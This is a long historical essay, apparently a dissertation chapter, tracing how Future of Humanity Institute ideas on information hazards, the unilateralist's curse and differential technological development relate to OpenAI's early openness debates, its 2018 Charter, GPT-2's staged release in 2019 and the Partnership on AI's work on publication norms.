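Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the essay, imagined a careful developer and a careless one working from the same published designs. The careless one finishes first by skipping the safety work, so full openness gives the advantage to the least careful developer. Alexander accepted that openness would be attractive if AI advanced slowly and was easy to control, because the main danger would then be one owner with too much power. His argument resembles the unilateralist's curse in that the most extreme member of a group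 decides for everyone. But Bostrom and his co-authors assumed that every actor means well and takes care, which isn't true of Alexander's careless developer.

Much of this overlaps with *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom had discussed the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of controlling an AI and races between projects. But the essay isn't just a summary of the book. Bostrom describes a "fast" takeoff, while "hard takeoff" was the usual phrase of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist outside the universities. The two sources are still connected, because Yudkowsky published an essay called "Hard Takeoff" in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose launch Sandberg lists among FHI's early outreach work.

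Hassabis had spoken at the institute's January 2011 conference on AI. Sandberg writes that participants there received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. Hassabis also had a commercial reason to object to OpenAI's openness, because it helped a new competitor recruit. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make OpenAI's entire staff "massive counteroffers".

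OpenAI later used Sutskever's reply in its own defence. In the main text of its March 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) quoted him on not sharing the science but replaced the remark about recruitment with an ellipsis. The post included the full email lower down, as a transcript by the GitHub user sdan (2024) confirms. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Savitt also confronted Musk with his "Yup" and asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its Grok model. "No, but it will," Musk replied, Robertson (2026) reported for The Verge. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to be open.

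### Bostrom's paper on openness

Bostrom examined the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which FHI issued as a technical report in 2016 and the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a lab could share some of these and keep others private.

In the short run, he expects more openness to be mostly good for society. More people can use and improve software that costs almost nothing to copy, and its inventor has less power to charge a monopoly price. The long-run effects are harder to judge. Openness makes it less likely that one group will monopolize advanced AI, but publishing code and scientific results also helps lagging labs catch up with the leader.

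Bostrom worries that publication could make the race so close that no lab could win while using a safety method that causes a delay or limits performance. Suppose the leading lab is a year ahead and needs six months to make its system safe. It can stop for those six months and still finish first. If publication has cut its lead to two months, stopping means losing to a rival that may have skipped the safety work. Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, because sharing them makes caution easier for every lab. He also favours openness about goals, but is less sure about capabilities. The overall judgement depends partly on whose welfare counts, because people alive today gain more from getting AI soon than future generations do.

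The report almost certainly came after the emails, which date from January 2, 2016, so it can't explain Sutskever's reply. OpenAI's launch may have been one reason Bostrom wrote it. The emails released in 2024 mention neither him nor the report, so they don't show whether anyone at OpenAI commented on a draft.

Bostrom also made the argument publicly in *Wired*'s April 2016 profile of OpenAI, where he warned against giving everyone a button that could do harm and wondered how the lab would differ from Google or Facebook if it held research back. In March, when a *Wired* fact checker had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". By then, the founders had adopted a policy of publishing now and perhaps withholding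 later, but had not yet made Bostrom's distinction between safety work and other work.

### Recruitment, money and Google

The other emails strongly support the remark that OpenAI cut from its 2024 quotation. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI needed to offer something besides money. According to Brockman, one founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus stock in the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The people OpenAI wanted valued the right to publish. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane explains that papers at major conferences bring status and help researchers get jobs and promotions.

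OpenAI appears to have cared less about openness once it had a strong team, as would be expected if openness had been mainly a recruiting tool. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had the field's most talented team for its size, and the reputation to match. He also wrote that the lab's number of accepted conference papers was a poor measure of it because "We don't encourage paper writing". This contradicts the founding announcement, and he gave no safety reason for it. He still wanted people to see OpenAI as a provider of public goods that kept its competitors "honest and open".

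The cost of computing also led the founders to start planning a for-profit company, because they doubted that donations could cover it. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that a competitive lab now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later, he wanted to increase OpenAI's supply of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000.

In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but continued to do open research, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free. He argued that Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was "exactly right", although Musk was mainly endorsing the proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla.

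Karpathy's argument has nearly the same form as Sutskever's from two years earlier. In both, OpenAI publishes an idea and someone with more hardware exploits it. Sutskever worried about an unscrupulous stranger and Karpathy about Google. Since the founders considered Google's control of AI a danger to the world, they could see keeping research from a competitor as a safety measure. Musk made a similar point about China in July 2017, when he forwarded an article on the country's AI ambitions and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". This overlap makes it hard, even for the founders, to say whether safety or competition came first as a motive.

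OpenAI once publicly distinguished secrecy for private benefit from secrecy for safety. On a mission page from about 2017, it promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create "formal processes" for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

### The Charter of April 2018

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, on 9 April 2018. Altman had sent Musk the text a week earlier, and Musk, who was no longer on the board, replied, "Sounds fine." The Charter's four parts cover broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation.

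The first part commits OpenAI to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Bostrom had proposed a similar "common good principle" in *Superintelligence*, but the founders' drafts of December 2015 also spoke of benefiting humanity as a whole, and few people would disagree with that aim. The third part is further from FHI's ideas. It commits OpenAI to stay at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the ground that safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. A strict reading of differential technological development would favour putting that effort into protective work, but Bostrom's remarks on getting superintelligence early show that the idea can also support moving fast.

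In the fourth part, OpenAI says it currently publishes most of its AI research. It expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", but that sharing safety, policy and standards research will become more important.

OpenAI's plan to publish less about its models but share its safety work is the closest match to an FHI text in the record from these years. Bostrom likewise argued in his 2016 report that labs should share safety techniques, but that sharing code and science may make a race more dangerous. Sutskever's 2016 email and Brockman's answer to *Wired* contain nothing so specific. Commercial interest can explain why OpenAI would publish less about its models, but it explains the promise to share safety work less well. Still, that promise was easy to make, since safety papers improved the lab's reputation and gave away little that competitors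 could sell. OpenAI has at least partly kept it. In *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog, its researchers say they will share early work that they otherwise wouldn't have published.

The Charter gives no test for deciding what to withhold and names no one to apply one. It also omits the second key of 2015, the formal processes of the mission page, and the promise not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI could therefore cite the Charter to justify almost any decision to publish less. When it withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it gave both competition and safety as reasons.

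OpenAI said that people inside and outside the organization had given feedback on the Charter, but didn't name them. FHI's members could easily reach the people writing it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, had helped write the report on malicious uses of AI that came out of FHI's workshop and was published seven weeks before the Charter. OpenAI was also looking for investors. In late March Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI, reported that Altman was designing an investment with a capped return for four or five large companies. She wrote that they seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons". Access is worth less if the lab publishes everything.

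FHI's ideas probably influenced how OpenAI decided which research it would share and which it might withhold. There is much less reason to think OpenAI would have stayed open without them, because it needed billions of dollars and was competing with Google.

The second part of the Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by FHI researchers Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had modelled a race in which teams can improve their chance of winning by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. Helping the leader would reduce both. Brockman expressed a similar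 idea, without citing FHI, when he wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race.

In a draft announcement of March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to keep the promise by merging with such a project, even if its investors received nothing. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned. DeepMind was the most likely candidate in 2018, and in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

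## GPT-2's staged release in 2019

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. It quoted that statement in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, and released only the smallest version. It released larger versions in stages until November 2019. The decision has unusually close personal links to FHI, because two people who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI worked on OpenAI's policy team.

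### The question in the Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. At least four of its 26 authors, including the lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at FHI. Co-authors Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. The paper described AI as a dual-use technology. For example, software that finds security flaws can help an attacker or a defender, and a drone that delivers packages is not very different from one that delivers explosives.

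"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) argued that open publication gives malicious people more powerful tools, and asked whether researchers should sometimes "abstain from or merely delay publishing some findings". It left the question open and called for debate. It also predicted that limiting the spread of a development would be difficult, because other researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. Critics of OpenAI made the same point a year later.

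Worry about malicious use did not start with FHI. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found is in an August 2016 Quora answer by Ian Goodfellow, a machine-learning researcher then at OpenAI. Goodfellow was disagreeing with people who worried mainly about superintelligence and seemed to think that AI would be safe if its goals always matched ours. He called that view "dangerously limited" because people have different goals and will build AI to pursue them.

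OpenAI therefore had an employee warning about malicious use 18 months before the report came out. The report more plausibly inspired OpenAI's decision to experiment with how it published, although OpenAI's founders had been planning to withhold some work since 2015. By 2019 Brundage had moved from FHI to OpenAI, where Clark led the policy team. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* credits Brundage with helping to devise GPT-2's release strategy. Both men certainly knew FHI's work, but it is harder to tell whether it made a difference.

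### Why OpenAI withheld the model

The most detailed account comes from Shevlane, who conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021 for his dissertation. The interviews also covered two later episodes, and he did not set out to study OpenAI's internal politics. On the decision itself, he relies mainly on two pseudonymous sources, "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, and "Robin", who worked on its policy team. Both were explaining their own lab's choice after the event. Shevlane also had ties to the people involved. While writing the dissertation, he worked at GovAI, which was part of FHI until 2021, and he joined DeepMind in April 2022. He attributes the decision to none of FHI's three ideas, so these ties do not appear to have made him eager to credit the institute.

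OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as its predecessor. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story by introducing an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Output this coherent often took several attempts.

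Staff experimented with the model during 2018. Cameron recalls asking people whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", and says most of them, including him, were confused. Some told him not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Another OpenAI interviewee mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. In December or January, Cameron generated fake news in an airport about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. His colleagues grew more alarmed after he posted samples, which he labeled with the number of attempts each had taken to show that he wasn't picking only the best.

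People could worry about GPT-2 without having read Bostrom. Newspapers had covered online disinformation heavily for two years, and OpenAI's staff could see the model producing it.

A second motive, which concern about fake news alone would not explain, was to practice for more dangerous models. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was also "a symbolic thing", a chance to do something other than the default. He expected rapid progress in AI, and thought that if researchers didn't start changing their publication norms while it still seemed "like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. One of the Malicious Use authors, who was at OpenAI, similarly told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" when it comes to publication norms, and that acting on them is harder.

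OpenAI gave this reason publicly at the time, so it isn't a later rationalization. In its February announcement, the lab said it wasn't sure the decision was right, but that the AI community would eventually have to deal with publication norms in some areas of research.

The third motive was to frame the discussion of text generation before other labs did. In January 2019, Google researchers described Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and his colleagues concluded that other labs would soon start talking about text generation without raising its dangers. He remembers thinking, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI also needed to be first because withholding a model achieves little if people can already download a similar one.

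The unilateralist's curse doesn't fit this part of the story well. A lab applying the idea would have become somewhat less confident in its own view after seeing that Google's researchers were looking at similar technology without much alarm. Cameron doesn't describe anyone at OpenAI doing that. He and his colleagues took Google's attitude as a reason to speak first.

### Four releases in nine months

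OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper, the smallest model and code for generating text, but withheld the training data, the full training code and the weights of the three larger models.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of the larger models' writing and a basic detector |
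| 20 August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement and a six-month report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code and a final report |

OpenAI first reported that the smallest model had 117 million parameters, which is why older accounts use that number. The licence asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label text generated with it, but Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce this.

In February OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it updated the announcement to explain that a gradual release would give people time to study each model and discuss its effects. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Later accounts tend to attribute this plan to the first announcement. For example, *On the Opportunities and Risks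 of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI released a small model in February to allow time for testing, for preparing against misuse and for society to adapt. The first announcement did not promise to release the larger models, though OpenAI may well have had something like this plan in mind.

From May, OpenAI also offered selected outsiders access to models it had not released. It signed non-commercial agreements that limited them to an approved project and barred them from passing the model on. Some partners received a copy of the model, while others could only generate text through a secure interface. OpenAI named four partners in August:

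- Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation persuades people.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon examined biases in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a particular subject.

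In Cornell's early results, 72% of people in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from a larger set, as a propagandist probably would.

Machine-written text was also hard to detect. OpenAI thought a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The difference matters because people write most posts. Suppose a model wrote 1% of a million posts, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also 49,500 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be.

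OpenAI also watched for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its full report on the episode, describes people discussing misuse in online forums but gives no evidence there that anyone had carried it out. This is reassuring about amateurs who talk openly about what they do, but a government or a professional disinformation group would be much less likely to leave such traces. Cameron says that in April a colleague at OpenAI "successfully freaked me out" by pointing out that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

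It is unclear how much the research determined the schedule. In August, OpenAI wrote that the findings on persuasion had made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. It warned that a partner's findings or malicious use could still delay the release of the largest model. When OpenAI released that model in November, it said it was doing so to help people detect GPT-2's writing. It also said it had kept to its plan, even though others had released larger models since August, to give the AI community a complete test case. Cameron told Shevlane that the number of similar models already available had also contributed to the decision.

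### The groups that copied GPT-2

Shevlane puts the computing cost of reproducing the largest model at around $25,000 to $50,000. Most students could not afford that, but a company or university laboratory easily could. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The first serious challenge came in late May from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In about two months, they had built Grover, a family of models similar to GPT-2 but trained on news articles. A user supplied a headline and a web address, and Grover wrote a matching story. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

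The Grover team initially withheld its largest model from the public, but published the training code and sent the model to researchers who asked for it. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. Unlike OpenAI, he thought "the biggest danger is not releasing it". A version of Grover was good at recognizing Grover's own writing, and he believed that without the model, researchers would have no defence when an adversary built something better. In September, the team released the largest model too, noting that others had already published similar ones.

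In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used around $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided for free. Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers called him and explained their worries about disinformation in more detail. Leahy took these seriously but still leaned towards release.

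He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that the precedent mattered more. Future developers, he said, would need time to check much more dangerous systems, and they were more likely to take it if other researchers respected a lab's decision to wait. Leahy changed his mind immediately. He did not want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm. His model later turned out to be considerably weaker than OpenAI's, so withholding it probably made little difference.

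Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size replica in August under the title "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". They had asked GPT-2's developers for technical advice but received no reply, and they did not discuss their plans with OpenAI's policy team. They trained ten models using about $500,000 of free computing from Google, and the first model was the best. Gokaslan thought someone patient could replicate GPT-2 for less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text, including the style of a conspiracy theory forum.

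Google also had a commercial reason to help the students. Its cloud division wanted researchers to write programs for its chips, and anyone who built on that work would then find it easier to rent the same chips. According to Gokaslan, the division's staff were happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code for training an even larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. The companies that supplied computing thus had reasons to make replication easier that were unrelated to whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

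Other companies followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which was then developing a conversational AI, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but held back out of respect for colleagues who had considered it carefully. Cameron believes Nvidia kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity.

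Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and calls the staged release a partial success. The Brown students' replica appeared just over six months after the February announcement. The value of the delay depends on how people used it. The partner studies and detectors were useful, but no platform had a reliable defence against machine-written text when the delay ended.

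### Hype, futility and open science

Some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt, while others thought it was a smart precaution. OpenAI had briefed journalists before most scientists could try even the small model, and it was raising money that year as it moved away from being purely non-profit. Critics said GPT-2 was only a modest technical advance. One wrote sarcastically on Twitter, "So it's dangerous now," after pointing out that the model's score for predicting words in Wikipedia articles was just 0.8 better than the previous record.

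Publicity may explain some of the presentation, but it less clearly explains why OpenAI spent months later in 2019 on partnerships and monitoring that few journalists noticed, then gave the largest model away. A lab that wanted to sell GPT-2 would presumably have kept it. Shevlane adds that any lab in this position will have trouble sounding sincere, because warning about the risks of a powerful new ability also means claiming scientific credit for it, whatever the lab's motives.

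Some critics called the staged release futile because they expected others to copy GPT-2 quickly. An assistant professor at New York University said that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. That estimate was slightly too short. The critics were right that OpenAI could not control GPT-2 for long, but a short delay could still be worthwhile if its purpose was partly to practise for later models. Robin also drew the opposite lesson from the cost of training. A large model is expensive to train but cheap to adapt, so the lab that trained it has a brief chance to influence how people use it and loses most of that chance by publishing the weights.

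The strongest criticism concerned research. Many AI scientists believed that it was their job to find out what GPT-2 could do, and that thousands of people trying a model would discover more than one lab and four partners could. Robin replied that technical experts could help with detection but had no special insight into how someone might use the model "in East Africa to topple governments". A researcher at a large academic laboratory told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a text generator with its detector was safer than giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that not everyone should get a machine gun, but said that researchers should be able to study them.

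Events supported the critics on this point, because OpenAI's limits on access helped to produce the copies that undermined its schedule. The Grover team had looked into OpenAI's partnership programme, but at that stage it offered only limited use of a smaller model, without the weights or control over the method used to select its words, so the team built its own model. The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get it. Robin later described the interface through which OpenAI offered GPT-3, the next model, as following up on "unfinished business from GPT-2".

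### How well the unilateralist's curse fits

Several groups could each release a full-size model, and although most of them waited, the first to release one decided the outcome for everyone, as in the situation Bostrom and his co-authors described. OpenAI therefore needed almost complete cooperation. If each of ten groups independently had only a one-in-ten chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one did would be about 0.65.

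The episode was an example of the unilateralist's curse only if releasing the model was a mistake. If GPT-2 did more good than harm, the Brown students made the right choice and OpenAI was too cautious. OpenAI's monitoring found no major harm, but that evidence is weak and covers only 2019.

The motives don't fit the argument perfectly either. Zellers and OpenAI come close to having the shared goal it requires, since both wanted to limit disinformation and disagreed about how. But the Brown students also wanted a public model that researchers could compare new ones against, and Google's cloud division wanted customers. The decisions weren't independent, because each release made the next one easier to justify. When the Grover team published its largest model, that model could add less harm than it would have in May.

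Leahy came closest to following the principle of conformity. He talked to people who disagreed with him, then deferred to a norm even though he still doubted that his own model was dangerous. But the argument that persuaded him was about setting a precedent for later AI systems. Nobody told him that, as the person most willing to publish, he was probably the one who had overestimated the benefits.

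Shevlane himself cites the paper on the unilateralist's curse in a footnote about the importance of coordination between AI labs, but none of the participants he quotes on GPT-2 uses the term. Its absence is somewhat informative, because Shevlane knew the idea, worked alongside people from FHI and would probably have noticed if his interviewees had brought it up. OpenAI's staff did write about the underlying problem. Brundage and two co-authors published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* in July 2019. Weights & Biases summarizes part of Brundage's work at OpenAI as a case for "collective action", a term from economics and political science.

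### What OpenAI's report leaves out

The main text of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* does not mention information hazards, the unilateralist's curse or differential technological development, and none of its 82 references is to a paper about them. One would expect to find FHI's vocabulary here more than in any other document, because Brundage and Clark were among its authors and it discusses at length how to publish a risky model. It does cite more practical work, including *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, in which Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) reviewed how other fields limit the risks of their research and asked which of those practices machine learning should copy.

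The report does not cite the Malicious Use report either, although Brundage and Clark had helped write it only the year before. They knew that work and still did not cite it, so the absence of FHI's papers from the references is weak evidence that those papers had no influence.

All three ideas have some counterpart in what OpenAI did. The resemblance is weakest for information hazards. OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, but anyone who had seen the fake news it generated would have worried too. If the staff were following Bostrom's paper closely, they neglected its warning that secrecy attracts attention. Leahy said that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", which made it more appealing to copy. OpenAI may have accepted this attention because it wanted a public debate, which would have been hard to start without publicity.

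Under differential technological development, defences should be released before the technology they defend against. OpenAI followed this order in May, when it published a detector and samples of the larger models' writing months before it released the models themselves. But the order could also have come from computer security, where coordinated disclosure works the same way. OpenAI had described its own approach as "responsible disclosure", an older name for that practice. The Grover team also published detectors, because it thought they were a good defence.

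The report comes closest to the unilateralist's curse where it argues that one organization's decision about publishing depends on what others decide, since holding back achieves less if another lab is about to release a similar model. This is part of the reasoning behind the curse, but anyone trying to withhold a model that costs $50,000 to copy would soon notice it without knowing about the curse. The more distinctive part of the idea is that a lab should adjust its judgement to that of other labs. OpenAI asked other labs to respect its judgement, but there is no sign that it adjusted that judgement to theirs.

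FHI probably influenced the decision more through people than through these concepts. Concerns about elections and fake news, along with the quality of GPT-2's writing, could have made OpenAI hesitate without FHI's influence. They explain less well why OpenAI responded with a public experiment in publication norms, which annoyed much of its field. The Malicious Use report had proposed exploring such norms, and its lead author was now at OpenAI helping to design one. Without him and Clark, OpenAI might still have delayed the model until after the midterms, then published it in the usual way.

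## The Partnership on AI's work on publication norms

OpenAI could delay GPT-2 by itself, but it could not set publication norms for the whole field. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members are companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to develop such norms. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and OpenAI and FHI joined later. It can hold meetings and publish advice, but it cannot control what its members release.

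Publication norms were an awkward subject for the Partnership on AI because its founding tenets include a commitment to open research. Read literally, the tenet covers research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications, so a company could withhold a model without violating the tenet. But many of the researchers the Partnership hoped to persuade valued openness for its own sake, and its corporate members could profit from secrecy. On its project page, the Partnership warns that a company might adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and present this as social responsibility.

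### The dinner with OpenAI

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner for people working in AI. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes how the guests acted as a review panel for an imaginary technology company that had made an advance someone might misuse. The panel had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model. The hypothetical advances included systems that generated video, found security flaws in software, or held conversations.

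The guests thought the company should estimate how likely and how serious misuse would be, and what society would lose through a delay. Many said it is easier to prevent harm while designing a project than after finishing it. They doubted that one company could suppress a result permanently, because other labs might be close to the same result and the news might leak. Holding back might gain only a few months or years, so the company would need a plan for using that time. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest asking how long defences would take to build, and whether a few organizations could build them with advance notice. They take this approach from responsible disclosure in computer security, although they admit the analogy is inexact.

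This is part of the reasoning behind the unilateralist's curse. But the guests treated the other labs only as a limit on what secrecy could achieve, not as a reason for a lab to doubt its own judgement.

In an informal survey after the dinner, 20 AI researchers disagreed about whether to restrict publication. Some thought openness was best in almost every case, while others favoured review before publication or sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, labs should follow common standards instead of each designing their own. This is close to the remedy of deferring to a group rule, but companies also have a commercial reason to want common standards, because the standards would bind their competitors too.

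### Bostrom's hazards and a menu of release options

The clearest link between Bostrom's work and the project is through two contributors, misinformation researcher Aviv Ovadya and Cambridge researcher Jess Whittlestone. Their July 2019 paper on synthetic media (images, audio, video and text that software generates or alters) distinguishes three types of information hazard, which they say are loosely based on Bostrom's typology.

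- A **product hazard** is software that people can use for harm as it is, even if they have little skill.
- A **data hazard** is detailed material, such as a trained model or code, that helps people with some technical ability but no researchers of their own.
- An **attention hazard** alerts people to a possibility they might have missed, such as using a cloned voice to commit fraud.

Data and attention hazards are Bostrom's terms, while the product hazard is their addition. They use the distinction to show that a measure against one hazard can make another worse. Researchers who avoid talking to the press about voice cloning may keep criminals from noticing it. But telephone companies may then feel little pressure to block fake caller numbers, even though blocking them would make the fraud harder to commit.

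Ovadya and Whittlestone also reject the argument that a technique is safe because nobody has misused it yet. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, but its developers had not shared their code. Once people have an easy tool and know that it works, it is hard to take away. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet". Slowing the ratchet gives others time to build defences.

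This partly resembles differential technological development, but they don't name that idea, and they point out a difficulty in applying it. Much of machine learning produces general abilities, so researchers "can't simply decide to build only 'beneficial'" ones. They don't mention the unilateralist's curse either. Their "defector problem" describes groups that gain a competitive edge by breaking an agreement to hold back, whereas the curse would occur even if nobody wanted such an edge.

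The Partnership made more use of another part of the paper, a list of options for what to release, when and to whom. For example, a lab could set a release date in advance, reconsider every few months, or wait until another group publishes similar work. The Partnership's project page repeats most of these options, often under the same names, but leaves out the three types of hazard. The list was the part of the paper that owed least to Bostrom, since Ovadya and Whittlestone had developed it after reviewing biosafety, computer security and the boards that protect human research subjects.

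Whittlestone and Ovadya returned to the subject that October, without citing him, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019). They observe that few labs always publish complete working systems, and that their reasons for holding back are often practical or commercial. They think established procedures would make it harder for labs to cite misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

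A researcher who delays a paper may also lose credit for it. The Partnership suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's text. The hash doesn't reveal the paper, but it can later be used to prove that the paper existed when the hash was published. Physicists tried something similar in 1939, when Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. *Physical Review* would record when it received a paper on nuclear fission and publish the paper later. According to Shevlane, the scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

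### Consultations and recommendations

On 13 and 20 May 2020, the Partnership held public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit. The institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) followed in September with six proposals. The institute wanted impact statements at every conference, longer page limits so that authors could report failed experiments, and a requirement to publish a project's expected results before starting it. It also proposed decision tools, a network of peers to assess models, and changes to peer review.

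Its most specific proposal was a risk score. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of various harms from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight for severity, and add up the results. The conference would average the reviewers' totals. If three reviewers gave a paper 10, 20 and 60, the average would be 30. With a threshold of 25, the conference could reject the paper, ask other experts or impose conditions, even though two reviewers had scored it below the threshold. Averaging would keep the most optimistic reviewer from deciding alone, but the conference could not stop researchers from putting the paper online themselves. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute worried that strict rules might create a "black market" for research, and that companies could use them to suppress unwelcome findings.

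The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper dated 6 May 2021, makes six recommendations for three groups. The Partnership did not adopt the formula.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report a paper's contribution and motivation, its possible consequences and the computing power used. 2. Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. |
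| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier in a project. 4. Praise researchers who identify harmful ones. |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers check whether authors have considered the consequences. 6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full. |

The figure for computing power helps others estimate who could copy the work. The fifth and sixth recommendations are separate because authors would learn to describe only minor dangers if a paper could fail for describing a serious one. The Partnership therefore wanted peer reviewers to judge the quality of the discussion, and other experts to judge the danger itself. Those experts could suggest removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

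The project had begun with a model that OpenAI withheld, but five of the six recommendations were to discuss or disclose more. The Partnership thought most research should be as open as possible and restrictions rare. It postponed the more ambitious proposals, including biosafety-style risk levels and an advisory body like the US biosecurity board. It concluded from the H5N1 dispute, the subject of its 2020 essay, that nobody knows whether the journals would have followed that board's original advice.

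### Where the three ideas appear

| Text | Information hazards | Unilateralist's curse | Differential technological development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibowicz and colleagues | Absent | Part of the reasoning, unnamed | Delay to build defences, unnamed |
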